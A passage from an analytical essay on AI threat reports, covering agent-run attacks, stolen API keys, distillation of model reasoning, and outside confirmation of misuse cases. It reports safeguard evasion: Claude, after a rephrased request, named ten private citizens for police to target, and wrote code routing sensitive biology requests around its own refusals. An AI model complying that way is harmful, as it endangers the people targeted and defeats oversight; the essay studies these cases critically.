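The difference may be partly that Google cannot see the calls to Claude and partly a matter of definition. In Anthropic's autonomous cases, a person had still pointed the agents at a target or set of targets. In Google's November case, the publication of a fix could start the work, and the pilot's operator did not need to pick out a flaw or write the attack. The companies' findings are therefore compatible, but their reports use "autonomous" in slightly different senses.

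Neither company can count agents that run on models the attackers host themselves. Google suspects that UNC6508, an alleged Chinese espionage group, installed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, inside its victims' cloud systems, which would have kept its prompts out of any developer's logs. Vehent (2026) argues in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that recent ARTEX campaigns relied on mid-level open-weight models, and that banning accounts has no effect on attackers who run such models themselves. The agents on the exposed server could call both local models and those of leading developers.

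### What people kept for themselves

Anthropic found that people still made some of the decisions, and the cases support this most clearly for decisions about money. Agents for the ShinyHunters affiliates could empty a database, but people decided whether to sell the contents or demand a ransom. In 2025, though, the GTG-2002 extortionist had already let Claude help decide how much to demand.

The human operators chose which industries to target, but it is less clear how far they chose the individual targets. GTG-10007's operators gave their scanning agents a starting set of industries, and each round of results enlarged the list for the next. Software therefore found many of the individual targets. GTG-50020's operator picked the AI industry and then attacked thirty companies in four days, which left little time to consider each one.

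Software has also taken over part of the review. In one of GTG-50020's arrangements, the workflow retested the agents' findings and put only those that worked into the final report. This removes much of the checking that slowed GTG-1002's operators, though a person may still read the report.

As with GTG-1002, the cases rarely show whether people made these decisions themselves by choice or because they had to. Either way, Anthropic's finding describes how operators worked up to August 2026 and is not evidence of a permanent limit.

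### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic doesn't identify the serious compromises in which a person directed every step, so readers can't check its claim that autonomy and harm are separate matters against individual cases.

GTG-10007's thirteen scheduled agents needed the least human involvement of any job in these cases, and they copied publicly available documents. GTG-20006's operators chose each target themselves and obtained hundreds of thousands of identity records and the private mail of diplomats and drone makers. A developer that ranked accounts only by how automated they looked would investigate GTG-10007 before GTG-20006.

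In GTG-2002, one closely involved criminal affected at least 17 organizations, while GTG-1002 got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, with much less human effort per target. The comparison is rough because a religious institution is probably easier to break into than a large technology company.

An outside case also supports the distinction. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The agent found targets and began attacks without human intervention, but the break-ins with a confirmed effect came from the hacker's manual work.

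Cheaper attempts can still increase the total harm by adding victims, even if each victim loses no more than it would have lost to a human attacker. Suppose one attack in a hundred brings in $50,000, so the average attempt earns $500. If each attempt takes $1,000 worth of skilled labour, the attacker loses money and gives up. If an agent cuts the cost to $100, the average attempt makes a $400 profit, and the attacker has a reason to try it on thousands of organizations that were not worth attacking before.

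Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described this pattern in November 2026, in a passage quoted by Whitehouse (2026) in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. It reported that agents had attacked organizations' internet-facing systems in quick succession, knocking some services offline and breaking into others. None of the weaknesses were new. The tools gave attackers no capability they could not have had before, but let them work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In some of the incidents, people took over once the agents had got in.

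## Stolen keys, resellers and mass copying of model outputs

Agents make each attempted attack cheaper, and a stolen API key makes the model free for the thief because the developer bills the key's owner. The developer also logs the thief's calls under the owner's account, which undermines account-level detection because it treats all activity on an account as the work of one customer.

That assumption is useful when it's true. If the online shop's account has requested product descriptions every night for a year and suddenly asks for help getting into a political party's mail server, the change alone is a reason to investigate. Comparing an account's new requests with its old ones fails if a thief makes the calls, if a reseller sends many strangers' requests through one account, if one operator spreads a job over thousands of fake accounts, or if nobody kept a record of the earlier calls.

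### A month on other customers' keys

In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, the French-speaking political hacker who broke into at least 14 organizations, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The targets included political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers.

Anthropic estimates that the hacker copied 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. The hacker also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a political campaign management platform, which included users' political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacker built a search engine that combined stolen material with tens of millions of rows of data, some of it from earlier breaches. The hacker then put the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

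The theft hid who was making the calls, but a classifier could still score their content. A reviewer could more easily separate the hacker's calls from the owner's if the owner normally used the model for different work. Requests to break into websites would stand out among product descriptions, but not in the account of a security company whose staff routinely test websites.

An owner might also notice a higher bill. A shop that spends $50 a month would probably question an extra $500, while a software company that spends $50,000 might not. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many keys the hacker used, what their owners paid, or whether a bill, a classifier or something else exposed the campaign.

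Stolen keys also make it harder to respond to misuse. Anthropic can close a fraudster's own account without hurting anyone else, but if it disables a stolen key, the owner's software stops working until someone installs a new key.

### Loot, computing power and cover

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's.

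The ShinyHunters affiliates switched to running their attacks with keys they had stolen from victims. They used one key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

GTG-50020, the criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, stole an AI vendor's keys to several developers' models. The operation automatically switched to those keys and kept attacking the vendor, which was then paying for part of the attack. Misuse can be hard to spot in an AI vendor's account because the vendor may send many calls on all sorts of subjects for its customers.

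Brokers also sell stolen keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to models until the keys' allowances run out. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly connected its customers to a different model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. Strangers' calls could then appear to come from those customers.

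Anthropic says the ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50020 stole the keys from its customers' systems and did not breach its own. Unless a customer reports the theft, Anthropic may therefore first learn of it from the calls the thief makes with the keys.

### One account, more than a dozen customers

A reseller relay has no rightful owner whose normal usage could serve as a baseline for comparison. One customer of the relay that served more than a dozen customers used Claude to draft an entire grant application for orthopoxvirus research in about an hour. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox.

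The application proposed to study how these viruses disable the immune system and to show that removing one gene made a virus less dangerous. This knowledge can help someone weaken a virus for a vaccine, or preserve or strengthen another virus's ability to disable the immune system. Anthropic says its classifiers allowed the work because it was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus.

Who is asking matters a great deal with a request like this. A long record of vaccine research might reassure a reviewer, or a record of trying to hide a military sponsor might alarm them. The relay's account could provide neither, because most of its messages came from other people. The account's details did reveal the reseller. Someone had opened it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and its logins came through the same intermediaries as those of a group of accounts that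 Anthropic had already banned.

Knowing which institution is behind the calls can help Anthropic's reviewers decide where to look, but it does not show that the work is dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Calls that leave no text behind

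Some customers have good reasons to want zero data retention, such as a hospital that doesn't want another company to store its patients' records. A classifier can in principle still check each call as it arrives, but investigators can't go back to read the calls or compare them with later ones. They may still have metadata, such as the time of each call and the account that sent it, but they can't use that alone to tell a grant application for a vaccine from one for a more dangerous virus.

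Anthropic writes that the blocked grant request "would have normally been routed" through the platform for life scientists that it uncovered in May 2026. This wording suggests that the request reached Claude by another path. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work outside the zero-retention service, so investigators could learn about the platform through those accounts without reading its users' calls.

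The platform's developers described academic researchers as customers who disliked Claude's refusals. The developers built a system that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model instead. Claude wrote much of the later code for this system after the developers presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. If the system worked as intended, the most worrying requests would never reach Anthropic, so even a complete record of the platform's calls to Claude would make the platform's users look more harmless than they were.

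### Copying a model through its answers

The largest campaigns in the threat reports involve distillation. A company might send a strong model a million programming problems, save the solutions and train a weaker model on them. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

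The copied answers are especially valuable if they include the model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Developers therefore often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and many distillation campaigns try to get the full version.

A single call in a distillation campaign may be an ordinary programming question. It is part of the campaign because someone later trains a model on the answer, which the developer can't see. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

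Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. It counted more than 151 million exchanges (roughly equivalent to calls) between May and July 2026. The operators collected the reasoning of two Claude Opus models, and Anthropic says Alibaba used it to train three versions of Qwen.

Google's best-documented case is much smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign would have sent 100,000 calls in about 48 minutes. The variety of questions put to Gemini suggested that someone wanted to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. Google doesn't disclose how many accounts were involved,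 which matters because 100,000 similar prompts would be much easier to spot from one account than from a thousand.

Anthropic's count of exchanges it attributes to Alibaba rose sharply over the summer. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The later count overlaps with this one, so the two can't be added, but even if it includes all 28.8 million, it contains at least 122 million more. Either most of the copying took place after 5 June and Anthropic failed to stop a campaign it already knew about, or Anthropic initially missed tens of millions of calls and found them later.

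### Would 860 calls a day stand out?

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, though some accounts may have sent far more and others far less.

A person could hardly type 860 requests in an eight-hour day, which would take almost two a minute without a break, but the rate is unremarkable for software. The online shop's script sends 400 calls in one night, and an agent that needs 15 calls per product would reach 860 after about 57 products. An honest companion app as busy as the dating-app network would send nearly 200 times as many calls a day, possibly all from one account.

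Whether a given number of calls looks suspicious also depends on the type of account. 860 calls a day would look very odd on a chat subscription used for recipes and letters, but not on a business API account. US security agencies allege that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). However, a programming agent on a subscription can also make hundreds of calls in a day of legitimate work.

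The other campaigns for which Anthropic gives enough figures had much lower rates.

| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | At most about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
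| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

The figure for Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, assumes that the 273 accounts sent all the exchanges in that count. The other figures are averages for each campaign. A limit of 500 calls a day would have caught many honest businesses, along with the average Alibaba account at the campaign's peak, but not the average account in any other row.

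Similarity between calls is a better clue than their number, but it's also common in honest pipelines, such as the shop's, whose 400 requests differ only in the product. However, an honest business has little reason to split one job among thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts. The Alibaba operators added the same instruction to each request, so their accounts resembled one another much more than those of unrelated customers normally would. In an earlier campaign, which Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, accounts also shared payment methods and sent calls with coordinated timing.

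Mixing in other traffic weakens this clue. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. CyberScoop reports that the US agencies also accused Chinese companies of spreading millions of requests across accounts and platforms, which would leave each provider with only part of the pattern.

The calls that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, are even harder to recognize. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded Kimi users' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real people had written these requests for their own purposes, so the requests were as varied as those of any group of customers, and each account sent only about six a day.

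In one case, a user who probably had ties to the Chinese military asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. The request passed through Moonshot and an account with a false identity before it reached Claude. The user apparently did not know that an American company was receiving the footage. If Anthropic had looked only at the account, it could have wrongly attributed the surveillance to whoever had opened it.

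### Closing networks instead of accounts

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time. It looks for metadata irregularities that suggest a resale network, then for evidence of who is using it. In February, Anthropic attributed campaigns partly by comparing network addresses and checking its findings with other companies. It also matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of calls to MiniMax's published product plans.

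In the Alibaba campaign, the operators had nearly 5,000 fake accounts in one group, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to another group. If Anthropic had found both groups before banning either, it could have closed them together. But the copying continues while investigators gather evidence, and at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, another week could give the copier about 20 million more answers.

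A shared network can also confuse attribution. Some accounts in the Alibaba groups carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic has to assign individual requests, not just accounts, to a company. It doesn't explain how it did this for the 151 million exchanges or how large the error might be.

Other defences don't require knowing who is behind an account. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract a model's abilities, and it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they belong to such a campaign. Claude summarizes its reasoning before responding, which makes the saved text less useful for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. The last two measures can reduce the value of the copied text even if the copier keeps opening new accounts.

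Stronger safeguards on one model can lead copiers to switch to another. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after its safeguards got in the way. Zhipu employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, specifically because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker.

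### Identity checks and the return of banned operators

A banned operator can often open another account. In May 2026, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the life-science platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, development of the platform had resumed through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no text.

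The ban still had some value, because Anthropic learned from the operator's new accounts that the chikungunya virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal and that the platform was sending more biology requests to other models. But these findings are also evidence that the work continued, with Claude helping to edit some of the results. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the case in September.

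The distillation campaigns continued after the first disclosures. In February, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. By September, it had counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July and more than 23 million from Moonshot between May and July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the bans had not cut off either company.

Anthropic's systems can require a user to prove their identity if there are signs of resale or of access from a country where Claude isn't offered. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. This makes replacing thousands of accounts more expensive, since each might need a real person willing to lend a name, or a convincing forgery. The checks do less against an operator who needs only one or two accounts. Criminals can also get through such checks. GTG-50020 had already collected verified accounts on exchanges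 and online marketplaces.

An identity check can't establish who is using a stolen key, because the owner would pass it and the thief could keep using the key under the owner's name. A reseller with genuine documents could also pass, then sell access to people who were never checked. To catch either, the developer still has to notice that the calls don't fit the person it verified.

Anthropic concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programs for trusted users. These programs would check researchers' institutions as well as their identities, and Anthropic wants to keep enough data to identify misuse. These measures might have helped with the orthopoxvirus application, whose author could have been working on a vaccine or on something dangerous. Honest researchers would have more paperwork and less privacy.

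### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations by publication. Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters in June, according to AsiaOne. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times either. The lack of replies doesn't confirm the claims, but it leaves Anthropic's account without a detailed rebuttal.

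On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning about distillation. The warning named six companies, according to MeriTalk: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", Chan reports.

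China's commerce ministry also defended distillation itself. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called it a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

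Some researchers outside the Chinese government have questioned the evidence as well. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that experts saw no proof for the American claims about Moonshot's new model, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. The White House had claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic's September report doesn't support that claim. It accuses Moonshot of copying Claude but mostly refers to Opus models, and Zhipu is the only company it describes trying to copy Fable.

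### Who is harmed by copying?

Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly. Tian has ties to the accused industry, and Anthropic later named SenseTime itself as a buyer of copied exchanges. But his objection doesn't depend on those ties, because a developer that calls copying misuse is asking governments and other companies to help protect its most valuable product from cheaper rivals.

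Google Threat Intelligence Group calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft but says it doesn't usually put average users at risk, because the risk falls mainly on developers. Romance scams and stolen medical databases, by contrast, harm ordinary people directly. As with GTG-1002, Anthropic uses the February cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back its competitors.

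Anthropic's main reply is that copied models are dangerous to everyone, because training can pass on a model's abilities without the safeguards that prevent misuse. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost any task, but Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, so it's hard to judge how much danger copying adds.

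The case for calling these campaigns misuse is stronger where they involve fraud. Stealing cards and keys harms their owners whatever the thief does with the model's outputs, and opening thousands of accounts under false names is not standard practice. If Anthropic's findings are right, customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek were also victims, because their requests were sent to another company's model without their knowledge, in some cases with working passwords for company and government systems.

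## What outside investigators could confirm

Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot depend on logs that only Anthropic can read, as does most of the evidence in its other cases. Outsiders can still check parts of these accounts by studying a propaganda site's articles, malware on victims' computers, or leaked documents about a front organization.

### A propaganda site before and after it used a model

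DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in PNAS Nexus, compared the site's output before and after its operators began rewriting news with a language model. Before their laboratory at Clemson University helped the BBC expose the site in December 2023, the researchers had downloaded almost everything on it, including 22,889 articles from April to November of that year, or about 94 a day. At that rate, DC Weekly would have needed about three months to publish as many articles as the French agency did on its 70 sites.

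Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied every story from a small group of other websites, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They changed little except, sometimes, the name of the source. From that day on, searches for the wording of new stories found no matches. The researchers could still trace many stories to their originals because both versions appeared on the same day with the same facts, quotations and pictures.

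Some articles also contained text that the operators can't have meant to publish. One from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. Others ended with notes about the slant the operators had asked for, such as a "cynical tone" towards the US government and NATO. The notice is strong evidence that a language model wrote the text, but weaker evidence of which model, since models often misstate their own version.

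Other leaked notes came from an earlier step, in which the model scored possible source articles for importance. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75. Wack and colleagues could not tell whether software selected stories by score or a person chose them and only consulted the scores. An editor who read the finished articles would probably have deleted the notes, so at least some of the articles likely went online unread.

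Outside investigators often cannot confirm that a campaign used AI. CyberScoop reports that analysts at the security company Recorded Future studied Election Watch, a site belonging to another Russian operation. Its text scored high on AI-detection tools, but the analysts could not establish that a model had written it.

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in a busy earlier period. The researchers chose that baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with the slump would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the size of their staff.

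Wack and colleagues measured the breadth of the articles with a statistical method that identifies 28 topics and estimates each topic's share of each article. An article's entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*. Entropy is zero when one topic fills the whole article and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, though the researchers call it almost twice as high.

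The figure is also an average of each article's entropy, so it shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not that the site as a whole covered more. A site that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero.

The change of sources is better evidence that the operation's range widened. Before the operators switched to using a model, they depended on English-language sites that already had the slant they wanted. With the model, they could translate Russian state media and add the slant to mainstream reports, many from Fox News. The researchers also used a program to score how strongly each article matched certain subjects, from 0 to 1.

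| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel probably explains part of the shift towards foreign news. Coverage of guns and crime still increased after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may not have planned this, since a site that starts copying Fox News will pick up whatever Fox News covers.

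For the survey, the researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analysed the answers of 880 American adults. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the website's credibility from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the credibility ratings were almost identical.

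The operators therefore got more articles without any measurable loss of persuasiveness, at least on one subject. The survey can't show how many people would have chosen to read them. DC Weekly's best-known story, a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, reached members of Congress, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. It was one of more than a dozen carefully crafted inventions. The rewritten news probably served mostly to make the site look genuine, so its readership would not reflect its value to the operators.

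### Attacks on hotel Wi-Fi

On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) reported that hackers had been tampering since early May with hotel Wi-Fi networks that show guests a sign-in page. The hackers redirected guests to fake Microsoft pages or to malware disguised as a software update. In September, Anthropic attributed the same attacks to GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose agents maintained its malware.

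Anthropic's and Microsoft's accounts fit together well. Anthropic says the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used compromised administrator passwords to change their settings. Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had got in, but it had noticed that many affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, which would make sense if the hackers had reached them through a few suppliers. One name on Anthropic's list of the group's malware also closely resembles the cover name Microsoft found on the hackers' main program. Microsoft ties the hackers to Midnight Blizzard because their techniques and choice of victims are similar.

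Other investigators had also noticed the attacks. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) relays reports of them from several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The security company ReliaQuest, whose findings Microsoft cites, thought the hackers wanted corporate travellers' accounts. Anthropic found that they were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. Both may be right, because an investigator who examines a hotel's network sees an attack on everyone who connects, while the hackers' later work with Claude could show which guests they singled out.

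Microsoft also says that the hackers used AI in a significant part of these operations, but it doesn't name the model. Its evidence is modest. One malicious program had code so consistent and so fully commented that its author might have used an AI tool. Microsoft also saw the hackers revise their main malware rapidly. Agents that rebuild malware whenever a security product detects it would produce such rapid revisions, but so would a hard-working programmer. Anthropic is the only source for the claims that agents did the rebuilding and that they ran on Claude.

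The two accounts are also not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so its statement about AI may partly repeat what they told it. Microsoft could, however, observe the redirected traffic and the malware directly.

### A radio station in Bangui

A tip from All Eyes On Wagner (2026), a project that investigates the Wagner Group, led Anthropic to the Russian-speaking operator who prepared scripts for Radio Lengo Songo. With partner news organizations, the project studied 1,400 leaked pages from Politology, Wagner's former influence branch. It reports that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, and that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took control of Politology's network in December 2023.

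Other journalists working from leaked documents support both points. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) quotes a draft strategy that repeatedly promises "assistance from the SVR". Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, found that part of a budget of nearly $100,000 in May 2024 went towards running the station.

All Eyes On Wagner also shows how such a campaign can harm one person. In May 2024, Wagner men seized Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organization, and the station published his photograph under a headline about an American spy. He was held for almost two years. According to the leaked documents, Politology paid $22,750 for 39 articles about the case in African media, or about $580 each. If most of that money paid for publication, writing the articles with a language model would not have saved Politology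 much.

The spending records cover 2024, well before the activity that Anthropic disrupted, and All Eyes On Wagner describes paid journalists and fake accounts without mentioning AI. Its findings confirm who was behind the station, but only Anthropic reports that the operator used Claude to write scripts, forge government documents and score the station's employees on their articles, partly by political criteria, to decide whom to dismiss. A recording of a broadcast could prove that the station aired a script, but not who or what wrote it.

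Anthropic also says outside investigators independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. This strengthens the attribution, but Anthropic doesn't name the network's operator, so readers can't look for that person in the leaked documents.

### A surveillance company's brochure

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose operator was building a platform to monitor social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and had it estimate each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each answer. The operator also had more than 255 invented accounts, probably for later use. Anthropic believes the work was done by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a company that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean.

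Three years earlier, Rueckert (2023) had described a 93-page S2T brochure in *When your “friends” spy on you*, written for Forbidden Stories. The brochure was among more than 500,000 documents that hackers took from the Colombian military. The reporters linked it to S2T by matching its graphics and technical terms with those on the company's website. It advertised tools to map people's opinions, track their phones, and run fake accounts that could join closed groups and send targets links to malware. One of its charts started from a "database of known activists". S2T did not respond to the reporters' questions.

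Rueckert confirms that S2T offered a product much like the one Anthropic describes. The brochure can't show that S2T was behind the account, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it made that connection. Anthropic says its findings "independently corroborate" the earlier investigation, but the resemblance to the brochure counts as independent support only if Anthropic first identified S2T from other evidence.

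The brochure also makes it harder to tell what Claude added. Colombian intelligence analysts were emailing it to each other in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so S2T was advertising automated analysis and programmed fake accounts before today's models existed. Claude may have made such a platform cheaper to build or better at reading Persian and Arabic, but nobody has published a comparison.

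### Three partial views

A developer can see an operator produce material, a social media company can see it spread, and the victim of a break-in can examine the damage. Each has to guess at the rest or ask the others.

Operators sometimes reveal the outcome in their later conversations with the model. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Within hours of a test launch, the group returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong, from which Anthropic concluded that the test had failed. Anthropic had only a limited view of the rest of the programme.

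A developer can also search the internet for text that its model wrote. While investigating the Russian state-media workers, Anthropic found a post from Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output word for word. Anyone can look up the post, but only Anthropic can compare it with the log of Claude's output. Even Anthropic could not work out what share of the outlets' material had passed through Claude.

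Malware that calls a model is an exception. ESET's researchers could study PROMPTSPY's request to Gemini without Google's logs because the malware had to contain the instructions it sent.

Even someone who combined all three views would not know what the operators could have done without a model. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm a group does with AI than without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Measuring uplift requires a baseline. Wack and colleagues could use DC Weekly's earlier months, before it used AI. Anthropic usually detects a group only after it has started using Claude, so it has to estimate how many people the same work would have taken.

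### Choosing the cases and keeping the logs

The complaints about the GTG-1002 disclosure apply to threat reports in general, because the developer chooses the cases, keeps the logs and benefits from looking both powerful and vigilant.

Every case in Anthropic's September report ends with banned accounts, so readers don't learn how often investigators suspected a customer who turned out to be innocent, or gave up on a campaign they could not attribute. Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in its hacking cases, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing what such models will do for hackers. Readers can't tell how much of this result is due to the safeguards and how much to misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

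As with GTG-1002, Anthropic admits things that an advertisement would leave out. In one case linked to Chinese security services, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the operator rephrased the request, Claude named ten private citizens for the police to target. In a related case, it complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Findings by Microsoft and All Eyes On Wagner also make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the groups it describes. Those findings mostly match Anthropic's account of who the groups were and what they did to their victims. Outsiders have confirmed very little about how much the AI contributed, which is what critics mainly doubt.

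Anthropic gives reasons for some of what it withholds. In its biological cases, it leaves out the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries because it doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm and thinks identifying them could endanger them. It gave Apple and Google details of how the dating apps deceived app-store reviewers. For the French agency's network, it published a sample of the fake news sites and says the full list is available separately.

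These are sensible reasons not to publish a scientist's name or a method of deceiving reviewers, but weaker reasons to keep the logs from everyone. An outside investigator who agreed to keep the logs confidential could check the published claims and read a random sample of the cases the developer chose not to publish. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities, other companies and research partners, but it does not report that any of them examined the underlying records to verify its account.

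### What the law requires

Developers publish threat reports voluntarily. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires them to report some incidents, but it covers hardly any of the misuse in these cases. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

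Misuse by a customer counts only if a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage or lost property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

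That last condition matters for automated campaigns. GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in, so a developer could argue that the campaign had meaningful human oversight and was not reportable, however much damage it did. The dating-app personas had no such supervision, but the roughly 25,000 people who talked to them would have had to lose an average of more than $40,000 each for total losses to reach $1 billion. The definition doesn't mention influence operations.

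Amendments to SB 53 also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which excludes failed attempts, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025. Under SB 53, Anthropic could therefore lawfully have left every campaign in its September report undisclosed, since none is known to have done damage on that scale.

Even if a case were reportable, the public would learn little about it. The law's text in AGORA exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that anonymizes and combines the incidents. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An exaggerated account of a romance scam would not normally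 break that rule.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes a single death, serious harm to property, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category might cover a large theft of personal data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. The reports go to regulators, and neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to publish an account of the customers it bans.

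## Patterns across banned accounts and how campaigns were found

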